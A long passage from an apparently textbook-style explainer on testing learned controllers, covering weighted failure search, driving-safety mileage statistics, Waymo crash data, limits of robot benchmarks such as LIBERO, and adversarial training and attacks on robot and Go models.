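On 1,000 random tracks, the tester would have about a 90% chance of seeing no crash. Suppose the tester instead uses 500 tracks with a hairpin and 500 without. Hairpins are now 500 times as common as in ordinary use, so each crash on a hairpin track counts as 0.002 of a crash. With about 50 such crashes, the estimated crash rate is 50 × 0.002 / 1,000 = 0.0001, close to the true value.

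The estimate is slightly too low because it usually includes no crashes on ordinary tracks. In about one test in 200, the car does crash on an ordinary track. That crash has a weight of almost 2, which pushes the estimate up to about 0.0021, 19 times the true value. These errors average out over many repetitions of the whole test, so the estimate is unbiased. But a single test can be misleading if the tester has neglected a kind of start that sometimes leads to failure.

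Uesato and colleagues scaled each start's probability of selection in proportion to the square root of its predicted failure probability. They proved that this gives the most precise estimate possible if the predictions are correct. Wrong predictions make the estimate less precise, but it stays unbiased as long as every start that can lead to failure can be selected.

The weighted method needed 750 driving episodes to estimate the true failure probability to within a factor of three with 95% confidence, while random testing needed 11,000. For the humanoid, the weighted method needed 15,000 episodes and random testing needed 510,000. These savings are much smaller than those for finding a single failure, because an estimate has to cover every important kind of failure.

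Weighted testing also helps a developer choose between policies. The researchers compared 50 versions of the humanoid from different points in training. Random testing found no falls in 36 of them, so it couldn't rank those versions. The version chosen by weighted testing was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing. The last version would have been a poor choice because reliability did not improve steadily during training.

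### When old failures are a poor guide

The search works only if the weaker versions' failures are related to those of the finished policy. In the ideal case, the failure probability is the difficulty of the start multiplied by the weakness of the policy. A weak version then fails more often than the finished one, but from the same starts, so its failures give the correct ranking of starts. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the method isn't sufficient if the finished policy fails in completely different ways. They suggest also running random tests, which at worst doubles the number of trials needed with random testing alone.

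Vardhan and Sztipanovits (2022), in *Rare event failure test case generation in Learning-Enabled-Controllers*, tried the predictor on a different task. They trained a simulated car for 15,000 episodes to brake in front of an obstacle on a road with a patch of varying grip, then searched for ten failures with random testing and ten with the predictor. On average, random testing took 30,298 episodes to find a failure, and the predictor took 24. Random testing depended heavily on luck, finding one failure after 518 episodes and another after 131,188.

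But the predictor's quality varied widely with the training process. Vardhan and Sztipanovits attribute this to the uneven progress of reinforcement learning, which can make earlier failures useless for predicting later ones. Their alternative fits a probability distribution to the starting conditions of known failures and draws new test cases from it. In the same comparison, it took an average of 6 episodes to find each failure. It can also use failures from other sources, such as road statistics or an expert's suggestions, and adapt as the search finds new ones.

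### Adaptive stress testing

Some failures depend less on the starting condition than on what happens during the run. Adaptive stress testing searches for sequences of disturbances, such as gusts of wind or sensor errors, that lead to failure. A reinforcement learner chooses the disturbance at each step. It receives a reward for causing a failure and a penalty for choosing improbable disturbances. Among the sequences w₁, w₂, …, w_T that end in failure, it tries to find the one with the highest value of

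log P(w₁) + log P(w₂) + … + log P(w_T),

where P is the probability of each disturbance in ordinary use. If the disturbances are independent, this is the most probable sequence that leads to failure.

Suppose a drone crashes if it meets either one extreme gust, with a probability of one in a million, or three moderate gusts in a row, each with a probability of one in ten. The three moderate gusts together have a probability of one in a thousand, so a search that penalizes improbable disturbances should converge on them. Shi and colleagues' adversary for ANYmal had no such penalty.

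Adaptive stress testing doesn't measure the total failure probability, because many sequences besides the one it finds may also lead to failure. It also needs a realistic model of how likely each disturbance is. If the model treats gusts as independent when they usually come in groups, the search will underestimate the probability of three in a row.

### How many miles without a death

A simulator can run 330,000 episodes, but testing cars on real roads is much slower. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated for the research organisation RAND how far self-driving cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. Their benchmark was the US death rate in 2013, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If R is the probability of completing a mile without a death, then n miles without a death establish this level of safety with confidence

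C = 1 − Rⁿ.

For 95% confidence, n is 275 million miles, which matches the rule of three. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

A self-driving car could easily fail this test without being worse than a human driver. A car as safe as the average human driver has only a 5% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death, and one with half the death rate has a 22% chance. Kalra and Paddock therefore also calculated the distances needed when some accidents happen. The figures in the table are for 95% confidence.

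| Aim of the test | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show that the rate is no higher than the human rate, if no such event happens | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Measure a rate equal to the human one to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show that the rate is lower than the human rate, if it is in fact 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

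The second row depends on the number of deaths. After x deaths, the margin of error is about 1.96/√x of the measured rate, so a margin of 20% requires about 96 deaths. The figures in the third row give an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. With 5 billion miles instead of 11 billion, the chance of detecting a 20% lower death rate would be 50%.

Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, argues that millions of miles, rather than billions, are typically enough to validate a fleet against a "Vision Zero" criterion for fatal crashes. He points out that models such as RAND's relied on the normal distribution. That objection applies to the figures in the billions, but not to the 275 million miles, which Kalra and Paddock derived from the binomial distribution without a normal approximation. More miles are also needed under Young's approach when crashes are rarer. He gives a figure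 of 1.9 billion miles for Sweden, because human drivers there already have so few fatal crashes.

### What Waymo's record shows

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not show that their cars were safe before release by test-driving alone. Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service in several US cities, has since accumulated a comparable distance while carrying passengers. According to Waymo's *Safety Impact*, its cars had travelled 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Austin and Atlanta.

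The next table compares Waymo's crashes, regardless of fault, with the number expected from human drivers over the same distance. The counts are calculated from the differences and percentages that Waymo publishes. The 95% ranges are calculated from those counts with the exact Poisson method, which Waymo also uses for its crash rates. They don't include any uncertainty in the human rate.

| Crashes with | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% range |
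|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | 82% | 79 to 85% |
| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | about 437 | about 80 | 82% | 77 to 85% |
| A serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% | 85 to 99% |

These differences are far too large to be due to chance, and they have lasted as the service has grown. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an earlier comparison over 7.1 million miles, in which Waymo's rate of crashes with reported injuries was 80% lower than the human rate.

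Bias in the comparison is a more plausible objection than chance. Many human crashes are never reported to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury figure to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported. Without that correction, the reduction would be about 74%. Waymo doesn't correct the other two human figures, which probably makes its cars look worse by comparison. It compares its cars with human drivers in the same counties, excludes motorways and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, but it can't adjust for time of day because the human mileage data are annual averages.

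The human drivers in the comparison include drunk drivers and people in old cars, so Waymo could do better than the average while doing worse than a sober person in a new car. Insurance claims provide a partial check. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study that covered 25.3 million Waymo miles and found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury than among human drivers overall. Compared with drivers of the newest cars, the reductions were still 86% and 90%. Waymo worked on that study with the insurer Swiss Re, and Waymo also compiles the crash comparison. But the crash reports come from a public NHTSA database, and outsiders can download the data and repeat the calculation.

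The evidence is weaker for rarer kinds of crash. At junctions, Waymo had 12 airbag crashes with other vehicles, against 241 expected, but for head-on crashes it had 9 against 13, a difference that could be due to chance. The estimate for serious injuries rests on only about three crashes, so its range is the widest in the table. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant comparison. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, 271.3 million miles would lead to about three deaths. Even a record with no deaths would fall just short of their 275 million miles, although the national rate includes motorways, so it is only a rough benchmark for city streets.

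These results apply to the complete service, including its sensors, its software and the staff who give the cars additional information in unusual situations. Waymo's comparison doesn't separate the learned parts of the software from the rest. It is strong evidence that an automated driving system can greatly reduce injuries where it operates, but it doesn't measure how a neural network would perform if it controlled the car alone.

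The totals also combine many versions of the software. Waymo tests each new version before release, but if one introduces a rare fault, the combined crash rate rises slowly. If a version has covered 5 million miles without a death, the rule of three excludes only death rates above 60 per 100 million miles, about 55 times the human average.

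## What a benchmark success rate leaves out

Few learned controllers have a record on public roads like Waymo's. Most have a benchmark score instead, which is the success rate on a fixed set of test tasks, usually in a simulator. To get from "this policy completed 97% of its test runs" to "this policy is safe to use", we need four premises:

1. The test conditions match the conditions of use.
2. There are enough trials to reveal rare failures.
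3. The score counts the harms that matter.
4. Nobody chooses the inputs to cause failure.

The conclusion doesn't follow if any of these assumptions is false. Most benchmarks run too few trials to rule out rare failures. By the rule of three, even a perfect score in 2,000 runs is consistent with a failure probability as high as 0.15%. An attacker can also use a printed patch or a textured ball to defeat a policy that otherwise scores well. Even with unlimited trials and no attackers, we would still need to know whether the test resembles the robot's future work and whether the scoring would count any damage the robot does in that work.

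### The LIBERO tasks

LIBERO is a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, and the standard test uses four groups of ten tasks. In the Spatial group, the instruction identifies a black bowl by its position, such as "between the plate and the ramekin", and the arm has to put it on a plate. In the Object group, the arm has to put a named grocery item into a basket. The Goal tasks include putting a bowl on the stove and opening a drawer. Most of the Long tasks have two steps, such as turning on the stove and putting a moka pot on it. A program checks whether the arm reaches the goal before time runs out.

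The best models now complete almost all of the tasks in the LIBERO benchmark. Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) report in *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* that 79 preprints included LIBERO results in March 2026 alone. They built a deliberately simple policy, with about 90 million parameters, to find out what a high score requires. The policy had no large-scale robot training and could not process language, so it received a number identifying the task instead of the instruction. It succeeded in 99.0% of Spatial, 100% of Object, 98.8% of Goal and 92.4% of Long runs. In three of these four groups, it was within one percentage point of the best published result.

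A policy can therefore score well on LIBERO without understanding language, so the score can't show whether the larger models understand language.

Jiang and colleagues also checked whether policies had memorised the exact starting positions in the test. They generated new positions with the same program, and the success rates of three policies changed by less than a percentage point. The scores are therefore reliable for new runs of the same kind, but a robot at work will also face other kinds.

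### Changing one thing at a time

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, changed the LIBERO tasks in seven ways and tested ten models, several of which were variants of the same design. On average, moving the camera lowered success by 62 percentage points, and starting the arm in a different pose lowered it by 60. Degrading the images with noise or blur lowered it by 40. Changing the lighting lowered it by about 30, as did moving or adding objects. Rewriting the instruction lowered it by 25, and changing the background by 23.

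OpenVLA-OFT, which has a second camera on the robot's wrist, succeeded in 60% of runs when the outside camera moved, but a version without the wrist camera succeeded in only 17%. The scores Kim and colleagues gave for OpenVLA-OFT in their comparison with DILL match those of the version without the wrist camera. On new camera positions in the final benchmark, the model with the wrist camera scores 56% rather than 10%, much closer to DILL's 68%.

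OpenVLA-OFT lost only about 16 points when the instructions changed. To test whether this meant the model understood language well, Fei and colleagues deleted the instruction altogether. The model did about as well as before on the Object tasks, and its success rate fell significantly only on the Long tasks. They then asked for a different object in the same scene, such as the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup. Success dropped to nearly zero, and the models tended to carry out the original task. The scene determines what the arm does, which is the same visual shortcut found in the experiments with swapped cameras. The standard test can't reveal this shortcut, because a model that always fetches the soup in the soup scene gets a perfect score.

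OpenVLA-OFT also generally did worse under combined changes than it would have if their effects were independent. For example, if two changes each leave a policy with 80% of its usual successes, and their effects are independent, together they should leave 64%. Tests that change one thing at a time can therefore overestimate how well a policy will do in a workplace where the light, the camera and the objects all differ from the training data.

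### Newer models hold up better

The final version of LIBERO-Plus has 10,030 altered tasks. In *RoboSeed*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) used all of them to test a newer model, a version of ABot-M0 trained only on the standard LIBERO data. The table compares it with three of the models that Fei and colleagues tested.

| Change | OpenVLA | π₀ | OpenVLA-OFT | ABot-M0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard LIBERO) | 77% | 94% | 97% | 97% |
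| Camera position | 1% | 14% | 56% | 66% |
| Arm's starting pose | 4% | 6% | 32% | 61% |
| Image noise and blur | 15% | 79% | 76% | 90% |
| Objects moved or added | 29% | 69% | 74% | 79% |
| Instruction | 23% | 59% | 80% | 84% |
| Lighting | 8% | 85% | 89% | 95% |
| Background | 35% | 81% | 93% | 94% |
| All 10,030 altered tasks | 16% | 54% | 70% | 80% |

ABot-M0 and OpenVLA-OFT score nearly the same on standard LIBERO, but ABot-M0 performs much better from an unfamiliar starting pose. This is only one model, run once per altered task, but it shows that the early results don't reflect a fixed limit of VLA models. Its failure rate still rises about sixfold, from 3.25% to 20%.

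Jiang and colleagues object that the changes in LIBERO-Plus go beyond the training data, so a lower score may reflect weak generalisation rather than overfitting to the benchmark. The distinction matters for judging research progress, but either explanation should worry someone deciding whether to use the robot.

Performance can also fall in situations that are within the range of the training data. In CALVIN, another benchmark, a robot arm has to complete five tasks in a row. Certain blocks always start the test in the same positions, although their positions varied during training. When Jiang and colleagues moved these blocks to other positions within the training range, the model X-VLA completed an average of 3.14 tasks instead of 4.17.

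### Equal scores, different weaknesses

LIBERO-Plus mostly alters the scene and the images. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) also alters the robot's commands and its readings of its own position. It tests seven VLA models on all 40 LIBERO tasks with 22 kinds of change, each at three strengths, and repeats each combination five times. With the unaltered runs, that makes 93,800 rollouts. The models' success rates fell from 79 to 97% without the changes to 40 to 63% with them.

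The next table gives results for five of the models. The last three columns show the strongest version of each change.

| Model | No change | All altered runs | Distracting text | Position readings set to zero | Commands five steps late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π₀.₅ | 97% | 63% | 71% | 71% | 35% |
| TBD-VLA | 96% | 60% | 61% | 1% | 43% |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 95% | 57% | 62% | 65% | 21% |
| AVA-VLA | 95% | 50% | 1% | 5% | 23% |
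| OpenVLA-OFT | 93% | 49% | 0% | 7% | 15% |

GR00T-N1.7 and AVA-VLA have the same success rate on the unmodified benchmark, so a buyer who had only that figure would have no reason to prefer either. But adding irrelevant clauses to the instruction, even just one, nearly disabled AVA-VLA and OpenVLA-OFT, while the other five models kept most of their success. The pattern was different for motion blur, which at its strongest reduced π₀.₅'s success rate to 0.5% but left TBD-VLA's at 64.5%.

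The overall fall in success is harder to interpret. π₀.₅ lost at least 21 points under the mildest version of every one of the 22 changes, including light JPEG compression, which people can hardly see, and a slight dimming of the lights. Yet it succeeded in 93% of runs with five extra objects on the table, the strongest version of that change. It would be strange for so many unrelated, barely noticeable changes to do similar damage. Something in how the altered runs were set up may have lowered their scores, though Chen and colleagues don't discuss this. If it accounted for 21 points, the changes would explain only about 13 of the 34 points that π₀.₅ lost on average. The contrasts in the table are too large for a shared cause of that size to explain.

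### How often the changes happen

Neither benchmark predicts how often a robot will succeed at work. For that, we need to know how common each condition is:

success rate in use = q₁s₁ + q₂s₂ + q₃s₃ + …

Here q is the share of runs that take place under a given condition, and s is the success rate under that condition. The benchmarks estimate s but not q. LIBERO-MOR gives all 22 changes the same weight. Ten affect the images and only two affect the physical scene, so image changes determine almost half of the total score. If all five groups of changes counted equally, the score of the weakest model, UniVLA, would rise from 40% to 44%.

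Suppose ABot-M0 works in a fixed cell where someone knocks the camera in 2% of runs. With the figures from LIBERO-Plus, it would succeed in 0.98 × 96.75 + 0.02 × 65.67 = 96.1% of runs, almost the same as its standard score. If people instead carry the robot from kitchen to kitchen, and the camera's position changes every time, it would succeed in about 66% of runs, or fewer if other things change too.

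Some of the changes tested are unlikely in practice. LIBERO-Plus moves the camera up to 75 degrees around the scene and up to twice as far away, which is more like a new installation than an accidental knock. Setting every position reading to zero imitates a complete sensor failure, and a well-designed robot would stop when that happened. Other changes are ordinary, such as the camera shifts of at most 3 cm and 10 degrees in LIBERO-MOR, which reduced π₀.₅'s success rate to 46%.

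Tests on real robots avoid the question of which simulated changes are realistic. Ye, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *StarVLA-α*, compared their own model with π₀.₅ and π₀ on 11 physical tasks, including opening a drawer and watering a plant. All three models score between 94 and 98% on LIBERO, but on the real robot they succeeded in 34%, 13% and 4% of runs, respectively. The tasks and the robot differed from those in LIBERO, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of moving from simulation to reality. But it does show that a LIBERO score above 90% is a poor guide to success on other tasks and robots.

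### Tasks completed with damage

Even under the right conditions, a success rate measures only what its checking program tests. If the task is to put a bottle on a shelf, the program checks only where the bottle ends up. The arm can slam the bottle down or knock over a glass on the way, and the attempt will still count as a success.

Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeVLA-Bench*, recorded what happened during the runs and checked it against up to eight kinds of requirement. Among other things, contact forces had to stay at or below 200 newtons, objects that weren't part of the task could move by at most 5 mm, and the arm couldn't tilt a carried object by more than 15 degrees. They left out requirements that conflict with the task, such as the limit on tilting when the arm has to put a wine bottle into a rack. For each remaining requirement, they calculated a margin, for example

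margin = 200 N − highest contact force in the run.

A run counts as safe if no margin is negative. Together, the requirements form a specification.

Fifteen of the policies tested on LIBERO had success rates above 90% but broke at least one requirement in 18 to 28% of their runs. MolmoAct2 had the highest success rate, 97.9%, but only about 80% of its runs succeeded without a violation.

The gap was wider in RoboCasa-365, a benchmark of simulated kitchen tasks. Depending on the policy, 38 to 56% of *successful* runs broke a requirement. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 had the highest success rate of nine policies (82%) but ranked sixth for safety. It succeeded almost twice as often as GigaWorld-Policy-0.1 (43%), yet each met the requirements in only about half of its runs.

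Some of these violations are minor, such as moving a salt shaker by 6 mm, so Fan and colleagues also measured severity. In about 7% of all runs on LIBERO, the robot completed the task but its arm reached at least twice a limit or collided with itself. For contact force, twice the limit is 400 newtons, roughly the weight of a 40 kg object.

The absolute figures still depend on where the limits are set. On one kitchen task, every successful run by every policy broke a requirement, so either the task can hardly be done within the limits or none of the policies has learned how. Simulated contact forces are also imprecise, and on LIBERO they typically exceeded the limit for only one control step. A small trial with a real arm found violations in 4 of 26 successful runs, which suggests that the problem isn't limited to simulation. None of the simulated scenes contained people, so the study measures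 rough handling rather than the risk of injury.

Other benchmarks measure collisions. *VLSA* (2025) notes that the arm rarely hits anything in the original LIBERO scenes, so it adds obstacles near the target or directly in the arm's path and reports the share of runs without a collision separately from the success rate. *Successful but Unsafe* (2026) studies robots that follow directions through a building and measures their contact with obstacles in both successful and failed runs. Some simulator settings let a robot slide along a wall after hitting it, so a run can count as a success despite the collision.

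Success and safety are related. In Fan and colleagues' data, 58% of failed runs broke a requirement, compared with 22% of successful ones. But successful runs were so common that they contained 3,324 violations in 18,000 runs, and the success rate doesn't show any of them.

Training a policy only on task success does not penalize unsafe runs that succeed. Fan and colleagues collected pairs of successful runs that began in the same state, one safe and one unsafe, and trained π₀.₅ to prefer the safe one. On the Spatial tasks, the share of safe runs rose from 85% to an average of 91%, while success fell from 99.5% to 98.7%.

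### Driving scores without driving

Some driving benchmarks use open-loop evaluation, in which the policy never completes a task. The score is the average distance between the path the policy predicts for the next few seconds and the path the human driver took. Some of these benchmarks also check whether the predicted path would have hit another road user in the recording.

A made-up example shows how this can reward the wrong model. Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second in each of 100 recorded moments. In 99 of them the driver keeps the same speed, and in one the driver brakes evenly to a stop in three seconds because a child is crossing. Model A always predicts constant speed, so its predicted position after three seconds is exactly right 99 times and 15 metres too far ahead once. Model B brakes for the child, but its predictions are always half a metre off.

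| | Average error after three seconds | What happens to the child |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.15 m | The car doesn't brake |
| Model B | 0.50 m | The car stops |

*Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar weakness in a widely used test. The test uses nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives in which the car goes straight about three quarters of the time. Models that received the car's speed and motion relied mainly on those inputs when planning. A simple network that received no camera images predicted the driver's path about as accurately as much more elaborate systems. The usual scores also didn't penalise a path for leaving the road, so Li and colleagues added a measure that does.

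In *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) compared open-loop and closed-loop scores on nuPlan, a larger collection of real drives. The best open-loop results came from a network that was given the centre line of its route and the car's own motion, but no information about other road users. In closed loop, a planner based on simple hand-written rules did better than the learned ones. Dauner and colleagues concluded that a system can be good at predicting a driver's path but bad at driving, and vice versa.

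Closed-loop tests such as nuPlan's score the drive itself, including collisions, leaving the road, progress and comfort, so they don't penalize a safe path for differing from the human driver's. But in the simpler version, the other cars replay their recorded movements and can't brake for the simulated car. Even with a more realistic simulator, test designers still have to choose which harms to count. The photorealistic turning tests, for example, gave a car a passing result after it ran a red light.

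### What a benchmark does establish

A benchmark score is good evidence of how well a policy performs under the test's conditions. ABot-M0 succeeded in 1,935 of 2,000 LIBERO runs, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 96 to 97.5% for its success rate on those tasks. A low score is often more informative than a high one, because a policy that fails in a tidy simulated scene probably isn't ready for a real kitchen.

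Benchmarks also help developers compare versions of a policy, provided the difference is large enough. Jiang and colleagues recommend existing benchmarks for debugging, quick experiments and comparisons with a team's own earlier results, but are more sceptical about claims of a new record. On LIBERO, the published averages were enough to establish a statistically significant improvement in only 19.8% of cases. If the result of every run were published, two policies could be compared from the same starting positions, which would be a much more sensitive test.

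Tests with deliberate changes can also help developers decide what to fix. Fei and colleagues further trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful runs in altered scenes. Its success rate rose from 56% to 93% with new camera positions, but only from 22% to 30% with new starting poses. The same automated process produced the extra runs and the test scenes, so the improvement is again mainly evidence of how the policy handles the kinds of change it has practised.

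## Adversarial training and formal verification

In adversarial training, an algorithm searches for the most harmful change to the training conditions within a set limit, and the policy trains under that change. Formal verification is an attempt to prove that no change within the limit can cause a failure.

### The min-max objective

Adversarial training replaces the loss L on each recorded pair of an observation xᵢ and a correct action uᵢ with the largest loss that an attacker could cause:

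minimise, over the policy's parameters, the average over i of [max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(π(xᵢ + δ), uᵢ)].

At each step, adversarial training alters the observations to make the policy's action as wrong as it can, then adjusts the policy to give the right action despite the changes.

Finding the exact maximum takes too long for a network of realistic size. Developers therefore use a fast attack, such as the fast gradient sign method, or repeat it in several smaller steps. A better attack might find a worse input, so the training guarantees nothing about attacks that weren't used in it.

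Resisting every attack within the limit can also mean ignoring useful information. Suppose a bend in the road makes 10,000 pixels brighter by 0.01 each. An ordinary network can add up these faint changes and detect the bend reliably. But an attacker allowed to change every pixel by 0.01 can erase the signal, so adversarial training teaches the network not to use it, and the network then steers worse even when nobody is attacking.

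### A robot that follows a person

Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021) measured this drawback in *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, using a wheeled robot with a camera and a laser scanner. An operator switches the robot on and off with gestures. While on, the robot stays about a metre from the operator and faces them. One network classifies camera images as "enable", "disable" or "idle". Another, the follow network, uses 541 laser distance readings to choose one of seven movement commands.

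The researchers wanted the follow network never to drive forwards at an obstacle. They used a more general form of adversarial training, which they call safety-domain training. A safety domain D is a set of observations for which the designer specifies the permitted outputs z. Training minimises

average loss on the recordings + λ × average over the domains of [max over x in D of L(π(x), z)],

where λ sets how much the safety requirement counts. Here the domains contained laser scans with something less than 20 cm ahead, and z was any command except driving forwards. Instead of attacking the network, the researchers calculated an upper bound on the inner maximum. The finished networks therefore came with a proof that they never choose "forward" for these scans.

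They tried three levels of strictness. At level 1, at least three neighbouring laser rays had to detect the obstacle. At level 2, one ray was enough. Level 3 also covered scans in which the other rays reached up to 4 metres instead of 3.

| Follow network | Accuracy on held-out scans | Scenarios completed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 84.7% | 7 of 7 |
| Safety level 1 | 76.8% | 5 of 7 |
| Safety level 2 | 73.4% | 4 of 7 |
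| Safety level 3 | 53.2% | 0 of 7 |

The scenarios included driving around boxes, through a gate and down a narrow hallway. Only the network with standard training completed all of them. With one result per scenario, the drop from seven completed scenarios to five could be chance, but the drop to zero could not. The network with standard training also behaved worst under attack. The researchers could make it choose "forward" for a scan with a large object 10 cm in front of the robot.

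The gesture network received ordinary adversarial training, which changed each pixel by up to ε brightness steps. Over seven scenarios, the network wrongly switched the robot on or off 2 times with ε = 0 (standard training), 2 times with ε = 1 and 18 times with ε = 2, although people can't see a change of two steps. The network trained with ε = 2 also gained little robustness, classifying only 32.5% of the attacked training images correctly, about the same as guessing among three gestures. Retraining only its last few layers may have limited how robust it could become.

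Lechner and colleagues sort such errors by where they occur. An output counts as wrong if its loss exceeds a threshold η.

- A *transient error* is a wrong output for a single observation when all observations within a distance ε of it get acceptable outputs.
- A *systematic error* affects every observation, as when a robot always steers slightly too far left.
- A *conditional error* affects one region of the data. The loss averages more than η inside the region and less than η outside it.

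The gesture errors occurred across all the scenarios, so the researchers classify them as transient. The follow network's errors were conditional. At levels 1 and 2, they occurred only while the robot was driving forwards near the border of the safety domains. The stricter networks also failed in every scenario where the level 1 network failed.

The researchers also prove that safety-domain training tends to cause conditional errors outside the domains. However, the proof assumes that the average loss on ordinary data is at least as high as the worst loss training permits inside the domains. This comes close to assuming the conclusion, so the robot's performance is better evidence.

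### Larger networks and better methods

In *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (2022), Lechner, Amini and colleagues tested 456 models to see whether five newer techniques had solved the problem. The techniques were larger networks, smoother components, better training settings, worst-case noise in the network's parameters, and vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches.

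In a driving simulator, most networks with standard training completed all 200 runs in summer and winter, the seasons in their training data. Adversarial training exposes a network to small worst-case changes in its input, with ε limiting their size. When ε was large, no adversarially trained network drove safely, although the larger network and the vision transformer did better than the others. Adversarial training also made driving worse under the large natural changes of autumn and night, which the training data didn't include.

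The results on the gesture task were more encouraging. The table shows averages over five training runs. The attack could change each pixel by up to eight brightness steps.

| Network | Training | Correct on new images | Correct under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small vision transformer | Standard | 94.1% | 0.8% |
| Large vision transformer | Standard | 85.9% | 20.8% |
| Large vision transformer | Adversarial, with parameter noise | 88.9% | 89.7% |

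Making the large transformer (304 million parameters) robust did not measurably worsen its ordinary performance, but a developer who cared only about ordinary performance would still choose the small one. Lechner and colleagues conclude that adversarial training loses an order of magnitude more accuracy than the new techniques gain. They suggest that larger transformers and better training might eventually close the gap.

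They had less success with proofs. Enlarging the follow network from 360,000 to 5.7 million parameters improved its accuracy by only a few points. No network with a safety guarantee exceeded 80%, the level they consider necessary for acceptable performance on the real robot.

### Robust training of vision-language-action models

For large pretrained models, the loss of ordinary performance can be small. *Robustness as a Transferable Skill* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests adversarial fine-tuning of OpenVLA-OFT, a VLA model with two cameras. The method trains only the part of the model that processes images, using adversarial patches. The table gives success rates on two groups of LIBERO tasks.

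| | Goal tasks | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no attack | 97.2% | 93.2% |
| Original model, patches on both cameras | 22.2% | 10.0% |
| Fine-tuned model, no attack | 96.4% | 92.6% |
| Fine-tuned model, same patches | 96.2% | 85.2% |
| Fine-tuned model, patches optimised again | 85.4% | 43.8% |

Fine-tuning lowered performance by less than a percentage point when there was no attack, and it seemed to restore most of the performance lost to the old patches. But new patches optimised against the fine-tuned model caused more than half of the Long runs to fail. The result for the old patches is therefore relevant only if the attacker never adapts to the defence.

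The protection also depended on the type of patch. With the older OpenVLA model, fine-tuning raised success on the Goal tasks from zero to 60.4% against the type used in fine-tuning, but only to 2.8% against a type that disrupts the model's attention. A different training method, SARF, reached 74.6% against the first type and 73.0% against the second.

On a real robot arm, a printed patch reduced average success over four tasks from 68.0% to 20.3%, and fine-tuning raised it to 48.5%. The study doesn't report re-optimising patches for the real arm, so an attacker who did this might reduce success further.

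Zhang and colleagues also got most of this benefit without adversarial training on the target tasks. They recorded how adversarial fine-tuning changed the model's parameters on two other sets of tasks, averaged the two changes, and added the result to a model for the target tasks. Averaging shortened the change by about a quarter because the two changes pointed in different directions, so the researchers scaled it back up to the original average length. On the real arm, this method raised success under attack to 45.8%.

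*RobustVLA* (2025) tested vision-language-action (VLA) models with 17 disturbances to their observations, instructions, surroundings and actions. Models trained to resist visual disturbances gained no robustness to the others, and disturbances to the actions reduced performance the most. The paper's method therefore also trains models on worst-case noise in the actions.

In *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026) show how a defence can remove information a robot needs. They used a coloured spotlight to make SmolVLA, a small VLA model, fail in every simulated run. As a defence, they trained the model on images with random changes in colour, brightness and sharpness. After this training, its success rate under the spotlight on one group of LIBERO tasks was 93.2%, slightly higher than without an attack.

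The defended model had achieved this by ignoring colour. It did just as well on the same tasks with black-and-white images. The researchers then tested both models on a real arm, which had to pick up either a red or a blue ball under normal light. The original model succeeded in 78.8% of 80 trials and the defended one in 48.8%, mostly because it picked up the wrong ball.

Watanabe and colleagues fixed this by varying everything except hue. Success rose to 95.0% in normal light and 88.8% under the spotlight. The same change did little for a larger model, π₀.₅, which often confused the colours even without the defence. The damage didn't show up on LIBERO because its tasks rarely require telling identical shapes apart by colour.

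### Three defences for a Go program

Go should be an easier case. The attacker can only make legal moves, and playing well against attacks doesn't conflict with playing well in general. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways of protecting Go programs from the cyclic attack that had beaten KataGo:

1. **Practice on attack positions.** KataGo's developer had started a small share of its practice games, at most a few tenths of a percent, from positions typical of the attack.
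2. **Repeated rounds of attack and defence.** The researchers trained KataGo against the adversary, trained the adversary against the improved KataGo, and continued for nine rounds. In each defence round, 18% of the games were against the latest adversary.
3. **A different kind of network.** They replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer.

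They then trained new adversaries against each defended program. The results depend on how far the program looks ahead, which Go researchers measure in visits per move. KataGo needs only about 64 visits per move to play at a superhuman level.

| Defence | New adversary | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack positions, December 2023 version | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
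| Attack positions, December 2023 version | Cyclic attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Attack positions, May 2024 version | Cyclic attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Cyclic attack, from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Cyclic attack, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds | Cyclic attack, trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic attack | 65,536 | 78% |

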